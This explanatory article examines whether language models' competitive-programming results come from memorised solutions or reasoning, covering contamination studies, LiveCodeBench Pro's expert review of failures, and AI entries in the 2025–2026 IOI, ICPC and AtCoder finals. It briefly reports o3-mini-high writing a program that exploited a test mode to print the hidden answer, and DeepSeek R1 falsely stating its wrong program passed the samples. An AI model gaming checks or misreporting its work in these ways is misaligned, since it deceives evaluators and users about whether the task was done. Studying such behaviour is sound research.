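GPT-4's official rating also fits its results on the new problems much better than its results on the old ones. A solver with a 9% chance on each problem would fail all ten about 40% of the time and solve all ten less than once in ten billion tries. The weak point is the assumption that the old and new problems were equally hard, which twenty problems are too few to confirm.

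### Copies on GitHub

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues made the same comparison in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, using more than 8,000 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023. GPT-4 wrote one program for each problem. They measured the pass rate, which is the share of a problem's tests on which the program gives the right output. GPT-4's pass rate was 37% on problems from before September 2021 and 16% on later ones, and GPT-3.5's fell from 27% to 13%. A program that passes only some of the tests still adds to the pass rate, although a contest judge would reject it.

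They also tested the models on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles whose answers are usually single numbers. The models solved some of the older puzzles but none of the 73 newer ones.

A drop like this could have several causes, so Roberts and colleagues looked for a more specific sign of memorisation by counting how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. If GPT-4 had memorised solutions, it should do better on problems that people had copied often, but only if those copies existed before the training cutoff.

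That is roughly what they found. An earlier version of the study, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), gives the full figures. Before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the GitHub count multiplied GPT-4's odds of passing a test by 1.045 (95% confidence interval 1.039 to 1.051). After the cutoff, the multiplier was 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014). Both figures account for problem difficulty.

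The effect is small, however. If the logarithm is natural, 100 times as many mentions adds 4.6 to the log count and multiplies the odds of a pass by $1.045^{4.6} \approx 1.22$, which would raise a pass rate of 37% to about 42%. Differences in GitHub counts therefore explain only a little of GPT-4's success on old problems. The counts are a crude measure, though, because they include mentions without solutions, and a model might memorize a solution from one clear copy.

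More tellingly, for GPT-4, the link between how widely a problem was copied and how often the model solved it disappears at the training cutoff. If the link existed only because people copy problems with standard solutions, which a model would find easier anyway, it should have continued among newer problems.

The evidence is weaker for GPT-3.5, since its intervals before and after the cutoff overlap. All of these intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treats each test as a separate trial. A faulty program often fails many tests for the same reason, so a hundred tests of one program give much less information than a hundred independent trials.

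Roberts and colleagues also gave the models a problem's number and asked for its title. If copies on GitHub had led the models to store whole problems, one would expect them to recall the titles of widely copied problems more often, but they did not. A model could still have stored a solution without storing the link between the problem's number and its title.

### LiveCodeBench

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, turned the comparison into a standard method. They collected 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, nearly all from LeetCode and the Japanese site AtCoder, and recorded the date of each contest. They score a model only on problems from contests held after its training cutoff, or after its release date if the developer hasn't published a cutoff. They planned to keep adding problems so that later models could be tested on newer ones.

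Each model wrote ten programs per problem. Its score, an estimate of pass@1, was the share of those programs that passed every test. The researchers left out the hardest problems because most models at the time would have scored close to zero on them.

They found signs of contamination in three families of models:

- **DeepSeek:** The company released its 33-billion-weight coding models around September 2023. The version without instruction training solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but close to 0% of those from September.
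- **GPT-4o:** Its score on LeetCode problems fell for those published from November 2023 onwards, the month that OpenAI gives as its cutoff.
- **Codestral:** This coding model from the French company Mistral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on those from February onwards.

The effect was probably smaller than DeepSeek's fall from 60% to zero suggests. LiveCodeBench has only about 18 LeetCode problems per month, so scores vary a lot from month to month. On all problems since September, the same DeepSeek model scored about 16%.

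Scores fell mainly on LeetCode problems and stayed fairly steady from month to month on AtCoder problems, perhaps because developers had collected more solutions from LeetCode. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that LeetCode problems might have entered their training data, after their models did unusually well on contests from July and August.

The version of GPT-4-Turbo that Jain and colleagues tested had a cutoff of April 2023, so every problem in LiveCodeBench was newer than its training data. GPT-4-Turbo's score showed no sharp change over the year. If LeetCode's problems had suddenly become much harder in September, its score should have dropped too.

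Jain and colleagues also compared LiveCodeBench with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises that OpenAI published in 2021. Some models did well on HumanEval and badly on the new problems. DeepSeek's smallest instruction-trained model scored 59.8% on a version of HumanEval with stricter tests but only 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Many commercial models scored about the same on both. Most of the models with a large gap were openly available, and developers had trained them further on example answers. That training may have included exercises much like HumanEval's, whether or not it included the exact items.

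### A before-and-after comparison with numbers

Whether a drop is larger than chance would produce depends on the number of problems. In Codestral's case, Jain and colleagues don't give the number in each period, but if the 511 problems were spread evenly over 13 months, about 350 would fall before February 2024 and 160 afterwards. Scores close to Codestral's would then be 128 out of 350 (36.6%) and 45 out of 160 (28.1%), a difference of 8.4 percentage points.

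The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far it would typically vary by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.366 \times 0.634}{350} + \frac{0.281 \times 0.719}{160}} \approx 0.044$$

The 95% confidence interval for Codestral's change in score extends 1.96 standard errors, or 8.6 points, either way, from a rise of 0.2 points to a drop of 17.0. Chance alone could just about explain the result. If the published scores cover only LeetCode problems, they are based on fewer than half as many problems, and the result is even less certain.

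GPT-4's drop in the study by Roberts and colleagues is much clearer. The same calculation, with 6,738 problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it, gives a drop of 21 points and an interval from about 19 to 23.

### When the new problems are harder

A confidence interval accounts only for chance, so we can't use it to tell whether the newer problems were harder. In the following invented example, a model has memorised nothing and always solves 80% of the problems that most human contestants solve and 20% of those that few of them solve.

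| Type of problem | Older problems solved | Newer problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Most contestants solved it | 64 of 80 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Few contestants solved it | 24 of 120 (20%) | 32 of 160 (20%) |
| All | 88 of 200 (44%) | 64 of 200 (32%) |

The model's overall score falls by 12 points, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 21, because the newer set contains more hard problems. The first two rows show that the model did equally well on problems of equal difficulty. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would see a statistically significant drop and might blame memorisation. Memorisation would be a much better explanation if the model had solved only 16 of the 40 newer problems in the first row.

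Human solve rates are useful here because contestants see the problems when they are new and can't have memorised the answers. Their results therefore measure difficulty in a way that doesn't depend on any model's training data. Codeforces ratings serve much the same purpose.

The measure is imperfect because contestants may improve over the years or get help from language models. A new problem that most of them solve may then be harder than an old one that most of them solved, so a model's score could fall within a row even if the model had memorised nothing. Some features, such as a long story around a simple task, may also make a problem harder for models than for people.

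Roberts and colleagues checked whether the newer Codeforces problems were harder. They divided the problems into four bands of difficulty and used a chi-squared test, which measures whether two distributions differ by more than chance. Their statistic was 0.073, far below the 7.8 that would indicate a difference. But they appear to have calculated it from the share of problems in each band instead of the number, which would make it much too small. Multiplying it by the 1,378 newer problems gives about 100.

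The mix of difficulties therefore probably changed. The statistic doesn't show in which direction, but if the newer problems were harder, that could explain part of GPT-4's fall from 37% to 16%. The change matters less for the link with GitHub, because that analysis already allowed for difficulty.

Comparing models with different training cutoffs helps separate memorisation from changes in problem difficulty. DeepSeek's scores on LeetCode fell starting with problems from September 2023, and GPT-4o's starting with problems from November, each close to the model's training cutoff or release date. A change in difficulty should have affected both models at the same time. This difference in timing is the strongest evidence of memorisation in the LiveCodeBench study.

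Researchers still use such comparisons on newer models, though not always with a good control. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand online discussions, compared posts from 2008 to 2018 with posts from early 2026 and found no consistent advantage for the older posts. But the old posts came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the new ones from the technology forum Hacker News, so a difference between the sites could have hidden the effect of memorisation.

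*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports a clearer effect on forecasting questions. The models were more accurate on questions whose outcomes were known before their cutoffs, with gaps ranging from 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini to 26 for Claude Sonnet. Claude Opus ranked second on all 208 questions but ninth on the 94 that were new to the models. A forecasting question is easier to answer from memory than a contest problem, since the model needs to recall only what happened, so these figures don't measure how much contest scores depend on memorisation. They do show that a model's rank can depend heavily on which dates a test includes.

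### LiveCodeBench in 2026

Current models solve most LiveCodeBench problems. Claude Fable 5.1 leads the leaderboard in Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench*, last updated on 1 September 2026, with 90.52%. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 43.44%. The top 50 models are within about seven points of one another, so the test no longer separates them well, and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, lists Gemini 3 Pro Preview first in its *LiveCodeBench Benchmark*, with 91.7%.

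These scores no longer have the protection against memorisation that Jain and colleagues designed. The version that Vals AI used contains more than 1,000 problems from May 2023 to 2025. For models released in the second half of 2026, most or all of those problems are probably older than the training cutoff, so a score of 90% may include memorised answers. Jain and colleagues warned in 2024 that a later cutoff would leave fewer problems for testing a new model, and they hoped to add a private set that nobody could train on. Zheng and colleagues point out in *LiveCodeBench Pro* that weak tests can also inflate scores.

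## Olympiad medallists examine the models' failures in LiveCodeBench Pro

A score on new problems doesn't show why a model fails the ones it gets wrong. For LiveCodeBench Pro, published in June 2025, Zheng and colleagues had medallists from programming olympiads label contest problems by the kind of thinking they require, then read failed programs line by line. Zheng and colleagues concluded that high scores came mostly from "implementation precision and tool augmentation, not superior reasoning". If they are right, success in contests is much weaker evidence of understanding than the scores suggest.

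The collection has 584 problems from before 25 April 2025. Most come from Codeforces and from the main contests for university teams and for school pupils. The researchers left out LeetCode because its problems are easier and more likely to be in training data. They also replaced Codeforces' topic labels, which any user who has solved the problem can edit. Users sometimes change these labels as a prank.

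Problems with a Codeforces rating up to 2000 count as easy, those above 2000 and up to 3000 as medium, and those above 3000 as hard. Even an easy problem can take a world-class contestant about 15 minutes, and more than 99.9% of contestants fail to solve a typical hard one.

### Knowledge, logic and observation

A knowledge-heavy problem is much easier for a contestant who knows the right technique. One example gives two strings of 0s and 1s and asks how few digits of the longer string must change before it contains the shorter one. For 01100 and 101, a person can slide 101 along the longer string and count the mismatches at each position. The counts are 2, 2 and 1, so the answer is 1. But the strings can have up to a million digits, and if one has a million and the other half a million, this method needs about 250 billion comparisons, far too many for the three-second limit. A standard technique,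 the fast Fourier transform, computes all the counts at once. Hardly anyone could invent it during a contest, but many contestants have the code ready to paste in.

Logic-heavy problems require a long derivation with no mistakes. In one, a program must count the ways to divide up to 200 numbers into groups. Each group's imbalance is its largest number minus its smallest, and the imbalances must add up to no more than a given limit. For the numbers 1, 3 and 4 and a limit of 2, there are three ways: keep them all apart, pair 1 with 3, or pair 3 with 4.

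Two hundred numbers allow far too many groupings to list. A solver can instead take the numbers in increasing order, tracking only how many groups still need a larger member and how much imbalance has built up. Each move to the next number adds the gap between the two numbers to the imbalance once for each of those groups. The imbalance never shrinks, so the program can drop any case that exceeds the limit. No single step is surprising, but the solver has to choose the right things to track and allow for every way a number can open, join or close a group.

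An observation-heavy problem becomes easy once the solver notices a particular fact. In one such problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing numbers from a list, and neither may take a number smaller than the last one taken. Alice goes first, and whoever can't move loses. The program must decide whether Alice can force a win. The key fact is that a player can copy the opponent. If every value appears an even number of times, as in 2, 2, 5, 5, Bob wins by always taking the value Alice just took, so she runs out of moves first. Otherwise, Alice wins by taking the largest value that appears an odd number of times and then copying Bob. The program therefore only has to count how often each value appears.

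This game is rated 900. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers rated at 1992 overall, submitted a wrong program for it. A human contestant rated 1992 would have a 99.8% chance of solving it.

Sorting problems into these kinds is partly a matter of judgment. The paper's main example of an observation-heavy problem, a game about colouring cells, also requires a standard theorem about games. The annotators gave such problems primary and secondary labels.

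### The scores in mid-2025

The researchers tested twenty models without tools, so a model could not run its program or search the web before submitting. The table gives the percentage of problems that six of these models each solved in one attempt.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1 | 53.5 | 0 | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4 | 25.4 | 0 | 1992 |
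| o3-mini | 77.5 | 16.9 | 0 | 1777 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3 | 9.9 | 0 | 1442 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 36.6 | 1.4 | 0 | 992 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 592 |

The best model was o4-mini-high, OpenAI's o4-mini at its highest reasoning setting. Its rating put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants. No model solved any of the hard problems.

Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the number of problems in each tier, but every percentage for the easy and medium tiers matches a whole number of problems out of 71 (83.1% is 59 of 71, and 53.5% is 38 of 71). The scores therefore evidently come from 71 easy and 71 medium problems, together about a quarter of the collection. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for o4-mini-high's medium score runs from about 42% to 65%.

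The hard tier may have had 71 problems too, or fewer. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a later model, counts 166 problems in the benchmark's set for January to April 2025. If Zheng and colleagues took their scores from that set, that leaves only 24 for the hard tier.

### What a score of zero shows

The zeros attracted a lot of attention, but they add little to the ratings. For a solver rated 2116 and a problem rated 3000, the Codeforces formula gives

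$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(3000 - 2116)/400}} \approx 0.006$$

On 71 such problems, the solver would get 0.4 right on average and have about a 65% chance of getting none. Hard problems are rated above 3000, so the real chance of getting none was higher, about 90% if their ratings averaged 3250. At that average, even a human grandmaster rated 2400 would probably have solved none of them.

The abstract describes the medium and hard tiers as "domains where expert humans still excel". Only a handful of people excel at the hard tier, so o4-mini-high's score of zero there distinguishes it from the world's best contestants but not from most other strong ones.

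The other two scores are odder, because o4-mini-high did worse than a human with its rating of 2116 on easy problems and better on medium ones, unless the 71 medium problems were mostly rated just above 2000. A human with that rating would solve about 95% of problems rated 1600 and nearly all of those rated much lower. The easy problems must average well below 1827, the average for the whole collection, yet the model failed 17% of them. It also solved more than half of the medium problems, although the human would have only a 10% chance of solving a problem rated 2500.

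This matters for the calculation because the formula describes how human success falls as difficulty rises. If the medium problems averaged 2500, a human would need a rating of about 2520 to solve as many as o4-mini-high did. That person would still have roughly a one-in-three chance of solving none of 71 problems averaging 3250.

### The collapse on observation-heavy problems

Zheng and colleagues also calculated a separate rating for each type of problem, adjusted for difficulty. For example, o4-mini-high solved 75% of one group of problems with an average difficulty rating of 1777, which gave it a rating of 1923. It solved only 37% of the problems on segment trees, a way of storing a list so that a program can quickly compute results for any stretch of it. But those problems averaged 2629, so its rating there was higher, at 2495.

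It did better than a typical grandmaster only on segment trees, combinatorics and dynamic programming, a method that builds an answer from the answers to smaller versions of the same problem. Most models rated below 1500 on game theory and other mainly observation-heavy types. Every model except o4-mini-high also rated below 1500 on case work, where the solver has to separate the possible situations and handle each correctly. Human ratings varied much less from type to type.

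One would expect this pattern if models relied heavily on stored methods, since they can't simply recall a new observation. Zheng and colleagues collected the problems during live contests, but they point out that the standard code for knowledge-heavy problems appears word for word in training data.

The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because observation-heavy problems in this collection also tend to have lower ratings. Suppose a model solves everything except for random slips on 15% of problems. The formula would rate it at about 1880 on the miscellaneous problems that contestants call "ad hoc", which have an average rating of 1578. With the same ability, it would get 2930 on the segment tree problems. Since o4-mini-high did slip on easy problems, some of its low ratings may reflect this effect.

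Slips cannot explain all the models' failures. A model rated 1500 on ad hoc problems solves only about 39% of them. The 1500 threshold is less revealing for the weaker models, since only three of the twenty rated above it overall.

Ratings also fell in the most recent contests. o4-mini-high dropped from above 2300 to about 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell nearly 600 points to around 1400. Memorised answers probably didn't cause the drop, because o3-mini fell too and the three models' training cutoffs range from September 2023 to January 2025. Zheng and colleagues suggest that contest authors may have begun choosing problems that are hard for models, to stop people from using models to cheat.

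### Reading 125 failed programs

The medallists then compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by human contestants of similar rating. For each one, they recorded whether the method was wrong or the code implemented a workable method incorrectly.

o3-mini made 34 more errors in the logic of the method than the humans and 25 fewer in the logic of the code. Its programs almost never crashed, and only humans forgot to set a starting value or printed output in the wrong format. On the other hand, 45 more of o3-mini's programs failed the sample inputs printed in the problem statement.

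This is the best evidence for the paper's conclusion, since experts read the programs instead of relying on the judge's verdicts. It supports the claim that o3-mini was better at writing code than at finding methods. But comparing failed submissions somewhat favours the humans. A contestant who has no idea how to solve a problem usually submits nothing, while o3-mini had to answer every time, so many human failures of method would never have entered the comparison. The humans could also test their programs on the sample cases before submitting, and o3-mini could not.

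Some of o3-mini's failures came on interactive problems, in which the program sends queries to the judge and uses the replies. In one, the program must work out a hidden expression using at most 500 queries. A version of the model with more reasoning, o3-mini-high, wrote a program that checked whether the input already contained the expression and, if so, printed it. The input contains the expression only in a special mode for testing other people's programs. On another attempt, the model reasoned for less than a minute and submitted a program that gave a fixed guess in almost every case. Even o4-mini-high rated only around 1500 on interactive problems, although the problems' average rating was 2152, so random slips are a poor explanation for its failures there.

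The detailed diagnosis covers only o3-mini. Zheng and colleagues report that quick checks of other models suggested similar errors.

### A 2026 count of failures without expert readers

*Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, a June 2026 study, sorted the failures of GPT-4o and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 by topic and difficulty. It used 315 Codeforces problems, 15 for each combination of seven topics and three difficulty levels. The problems came from the collection DeepMind built to train AlphaCode, so they were much older than either model's training cutoff. The study acknowledges that it does not separate recall from reasoning.

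When the prompt asked for a plan and a mathematical proof before the code, GPT-4o's solve rate fell from 46.0% to 36.8%, while Claude's rose slightly from 62.2% to 63.5%. GPT-4o did worst on greedy problems, in which the solver takes the best-looking option at each step and has to be sure that this leads to the best result overall. Zheng and colleagues had also found these difficult for models. But GPT-4o solved only six fewer greedy problems than problems in each of its best topics, out of 45 per topic. Claude, the newer model, showed no special weakness on greedy problems, solving 64.4% of them, slightly more than its average.

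On the hardest level, which began at a rating of 1901, Claude solved 28.6% of problems and GPT-4o solved 9.5%. These figures are weak evidence of what a 2026 model can do, because the study limited each answer to 2,048 tokens. In LiveCodeBench Pro, o4-mini-high had used an average of nearly 24,000 tokens per problem. The limit cut off some of Claude's answers, and Claude's compile errors rose from 9 to 31 when it had to write a proof first. However, memorised solutions and the small number of public tests probably raised both models' scores.

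The study attributes most failures to faulty reasoning because 92% of GPT-4o's failures and 70% of Claude's received the verdict "wrong answer". But either a bad method or a single misplaced symbol can produce that verdict. Zheng and colleagues' medallists read the code, so they could tell which was responsible.

### Whether tools and careful coding explain the scores

OpenAI reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with access to a terminal and several attempts per problem. Zheng and colleagues tested o4-mini at its medium setting without tools, and it rated 1793 with one attempt and 2334 with ten. They conjectured that tools accounted for most of the remaining gap of about 400 points. o4-mini-high was also tested without tools, so they cannot explain its rating of 2116.

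The researchers didn't test the model with and without tools on the same problems, so the 400-point figure is a guess based on subtraction. The high setting had an advantage of 323 points at one attempt. If it kept all of that at ten attempts, it would reach 2657 without tools, leaving a gap of only 62 points. The advantage would probably shrink, so tools may well have contributed more than 62 points. The researchers tried the high setting at most three times per problem because each run through the problems cost about $200.

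One of their case studies shows how tools can help. In the problem, a solver may repeatedly choose any number in a list, increase it by 1 and move it to the end. The aim is to get the smallest possible first number, then the smallest possible second number, and so on. DeepSeek R1, without tools, produced a program that moved only the numbers with a smaller one somewhere to their right. For the list 5, 2, 1, 4, this gives 1, 4, 3, 6, but moving the 4 as well gives 1, 3, 5, 6, which is better. R1 nevertheless wrote that its program passed all the samples.

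o4-mini-high, this time with a terminal, initially tried a rule that gave the same wrong result. It then wrote a slow program that tried every possible sequence of moves on short lists, compared the answers, and found that its rule failed on exactly this list. After two more corrections it had a rule that worked.

The terminal ran the comparison, but the model had to devise the test, interpret the failure and repair the rule. That looks more like reasoning than a substitute for it. Human contestants also compile and test their programs, so their ratings reflect the same kind of help. Some observation-heavy problems practically require running code. The solution to the colouring game, for example, depends on a pattern that repeats every 34 entries in a table of results, which people normally find by running a small program.

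Careful coding isn't a good explanation for the top score either. Without tools, o4-mini-high produced what Zheng and colleagues call an unprecedented number of compile errors, yet it still came first.

Comparisons between related models also suggest that reasoning mattered. DeepSeek's R1, a version of its V3 model trained to reason, was rated 1442, while V3 was rated 557. R1's advantage was nearly 1,400 points in combinatorics and about 700 on segment trees, but small in game theory. This supports the narrower conclusion that, in early 2025, training models to reason helped greatly with long derivations and much less with finding new observations. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless kept the phrase "not superior reasoning" when they published the paper at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

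### How later models scored

Google DeepMind's February model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), rates the model at 2887 on LiveCodeBench Pro, compared with 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2393 for GPT-5.2. The card does not break the ratings down by tier, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* omits the hard tier. Under the rating formula, a solver rated 2887 has a 34% chance of solving a problem rated 3000 and an 11% chance of solving one rated 3250. If it attempted 71 problems averaging 3250, the chance of solving none would be about 1 in 4,000. The zero on hard problems was therefore very probably specific to the models of early 2025.

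The newer ratings have less protection against memorisation. Meta's *muse spark eval methodology* describes a test on the benchmark's problems from April to June 2025, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used problems from January to July 2025. Models released in 2026 may have trained on solutions to those problems. Google's model card doesn't give the dates of its problems, but it refers readers to the same description of training data for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Gemini 3 Pro, which makes memorised answers a less likely explanation for the 448-point gap between them.

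The weakness on observation-heavy problems seems to have shrunk too. Problems in Codeforces' Division 2 contests often require a creative trick, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated only 1433 in them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 83.5% of 53 Division 2 problems, averaged over eight attempts. That test is less strict, since its problems date from September 2024 to February 2025 and it uses the paper's own hidden tests.

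There is also better evidence that high scores do not require tools. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports that Seed 2.0 Pro solved 73% of the problems from five university contests held between September and November 2025, enough for a gold medal in each. The model could not run code, but a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the medallists' line-by-line reading on a 2026 model. The newer scores show that models solve many more problems, but they do not establish whether the remaining failures still come mostly from choosing the wrong method.

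## AI systems in live programming contests, 2025 and 2026

Live contests avoid the main weakness of the newer LiveCodeBench Pro scores, that models may have trained on the solutions. The organisers keep the problems secret until the contest starts, then give them to people and machines at the same time. A system that finished training before the start cannot have memorised the solutions, and it cannot look them up without internet access.

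A live contest is the strongest available guard against leaked answers, because hardly anyone outside the organising committee has a solution to leak. The contest's own judge runs the programs on its full set of hidden tests, and strong human contestants attempt the same problems without having seen them. Testing a model on problems newer than its training cutoff is nearly as good a guard, but readers have to trust the stated cutoff date.

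### OpenAI at the informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an annual contest for secondary-school students, with three problems on each of two five-hour days. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks with different limits on the input, so a program that is too slow for the largest inputs can still earn part of the score. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts. About one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal.

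OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 trained further on programming. The company's report, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), describes a test-time search much like AlphaCode's. The team gave o1-ioi each subtask separately and had it write 10,000 programs for each, though elsewhere the report gives that figure per problem. The model also wrote programs to generate random test inputs, and others to check that those inputs obeyed the subtask's limits.

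The system grouped the candidates by their outputs on 256 of these inputs. It then ranked the groups using a trained scoring model, with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and the public tests. OpenAI had tuned the penalties on olympiads from earlier years. The system submitted the best candidate for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest. Once it had solved a subtask, it could use the solution to check candidates for more general subtasks, because a correct program must give the same outputs on the inputs the subtasks share.

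With the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the students, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 randomly chosen candidates per problem would have averaged 156 points. With a limit of 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it would have scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. So o1-ioi had written programs good enough for gold, but its elaborate selection method often failed to pick them. The method gained 57 points over random choice but left the score about 149 points below what the higher submission limit would have allowed.

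Discarding programs that failed the public tests was the simplest part of the search and may have been the most useful. In simulated Codeforces contests, it raised o1-ioi's rating from 1807 to 2092. The full method raised it to 2214.

OpenAI later tried a newer model, o3, on the same six olympiad problems. The team generated 1,024 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. These earned 395.64 points. While reasoning, o3 often tested its programs against slow but reliable ones, as o4-mini-high did in the LiveCodeBench Pro case study. It thus did for itself some of the checking that engineers had built around o1-ioi. The test was not live, so the evidence that o3 had not already seen the problems is that the contest took place after its training cutoff and that OpenAI searched for leaked problems and found none.

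In 2025 OpenAI entered the olympiad's online track, with the usual time limit and 50 submissions per problem. It placed sixth against the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). This time OpenAI used several general reasoning models and did not train one for the contest. Another model and a simple rule picked the programs to submit. The strongest general model had recently earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

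OpenAI rose from the 49th percentile to the 98th in a year while removing most of its contest-specific engineering. Better general models are the most likely explanation, though the system may also have used more computation.

### The university finals of 2025

At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer for five hours. Unlike the IOI, the ICPC gives no partial credit. Teams that solve the same number of problems are ranked by total time, with 20 extra minutes for each wrong submission on a problem they eventually solve. In September 2025, 139 teams attempted 12 problems in Baku. The winners, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to the contest archive CPHOF (2025).

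OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. Willison (2025) quotes the company's account, in which GPT-5 and an unreleased reasoning model both wrote solutions and the unreleased model chose which to submit. The first submission was correct on 11 problems. The unreleased model solved the hardest problem on the ninth submission, although VentureBeat credited GPT-5 with the perfect score. The models could compile and test their programs but had no internet access, as an OpenAI researcher later confirmed.

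The 11 correct first submissions may be more revealing than the total, because each time the system picked a correct program before the judge gave any verdict, however many programs the models had written. A year earlier, o1-ioi had been bad at picking correct programs.

Google took part remotely with an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which started ten minutes after the students and solved 10 problems. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that the model solved eight problems within 45 minutes and the other two within three hours. Several copies of Gemini each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and revised their work using all the attempts.

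Google gives a total time of 677 minutes and says that this would have earned second place. Gemini would still place second if that figure leaves out penalties. It made 17 submissions for the 10 problems it solved, according to a comment on a Codeforces post by the user jonathanirvings. The seven wrong submissions would add at most 140 minutes, bringing the total to 817, compared with 1,116 for the best human team that solved 10 problems.

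Both systems solved Problem C, which no human team solved. In the problem, a network of ducts carries liquid to a set of reservoirs. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, and a program must find the setting that fills all the reservoirs as quickly as possible. The program can't try every setting because there are infinitely many.

Gemini solved it by giving each reservoir a weight for how much the flow into it counts. For any fixed set of weights, dynamic programming finds the setting with the highest weighted total flow. Gemini then applied the minimax theorem from game theory, which implies that the smallest value of this highest total across all choices of weights equals the best possible flow into the slowest-filling reservoir.

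In a much simpler case, a supply of one litre a minute can be split in any way between two equal reservoirs. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the highest weighted total is 0.7, reached by sending everything to the first reservoir. With equal weights, the highest total is 0.5, which is the lowest it can be for any weights that add up to 1. Each reservoir can therefore get half a litre a minute, as one would expect. In the contest problem, the highest total forms a bowl shape as the weights vary, so a program can find the lowest point by repeatedly narrowing the range of weights.

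Problem C is about ducts, and a solver has to notice that the minimax theorem applies. The theorem is in many textbooks, so Gemini didn't have to invent it. It is hard to say how far solving this problem puts Gemini ahead of the students. Each team had five hours and one keyboard for 12 problems, so some teams might have solved Problem C if they had worked on nothing else. Human teams also solved both of the problems that Gemini missed.

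### The AtCoder finals

The AtCoder World Tour Finals bring some of the world's best programmers to Japan for two contests. In the algorithm division, contestants write programs that must give exact answers, as at the ICPC. In the heuristic division, they spend the whole contest on one optimisation problem. Finding the optimal answer is impractical, so they compete to find the best one they can.

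OpenAI entered only the heuristic division in 2025. Its models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The model it entered worked for ten hours without human help, under the same rules as the finalists, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. It led for most of the contest but finished second to Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee who competes as "Psyho".

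Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the company's agent placed 21st among 1,000 people in a live heuristic contest in May 2025. In a later four-hour contest the agent came first, ahead of 804 people, and Sakana AI says it found a better method than the problem setters had in mind. In heuristic contests, a program can try thousands of small changes and keep whatever raises the score, so a high rank is somewhat weaker evidence of insight than an exact solution to a hard algorithm problem.

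In 2026 OpenAI won both divisions. The heuristic contest consisted of one problem over two days, and contestants had to wait at least five minutes between submissions. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) explains that the final ranking used different inputs from those used for the provisional scores. A program that did well only on the provisional inputs would therefore not have won. Understanding AI reports that the organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour people. Dębiak guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score.

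The algorithm final took place the next day. The 12 human finalists and OpenAI's system had seven hours to solve five problems. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists A and B at 900 points each, C at 1,500, and D and E at 2,500 each. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved problems A, B and C at about the same pace as earlier contests in testing, where it typically finished every problem within an hour. After two hours, it had made several failed attempts at D and E, while no human had solved more than one problem. It solved D after about three hours, and E last. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that D and E were much harder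 than any AtCoder problem the team had seen before.

Different problems were hard for the human finalists and for the machine. No human solved C or E, but C gave the machine little trouble. The best human's 4,300 points can only have come from A, B and D, so at least one person solved a problem that had held up the machine for hours. Some finalists may have skipped C to work on D, which was worth 1,000 points more, so the standings don't show how hard C would have been for someone who spent the whole day on it.

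Dębiak described AtCoder's algorithm problems as needing a lot of thought and relatively little code. Careful coding, which the LiveCodeBench Pro team gave as the main reason for high scores in early 2025, is therefore a poor explanation here.

The failed attempts are also evidence against memorisation, because a system that had memorised a solution would normally produce it at once. Dębiak said that AI had moved past the stage where it either found a correct solution quickly or was helpless. However, the penalty for wrong submissions is small, because AtCoder adds only five minutes for each and uses the time only to break ties.

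The system had no internet access. Minaiev described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, with a small amount of extra software that let it use more computation during the contest. He said OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

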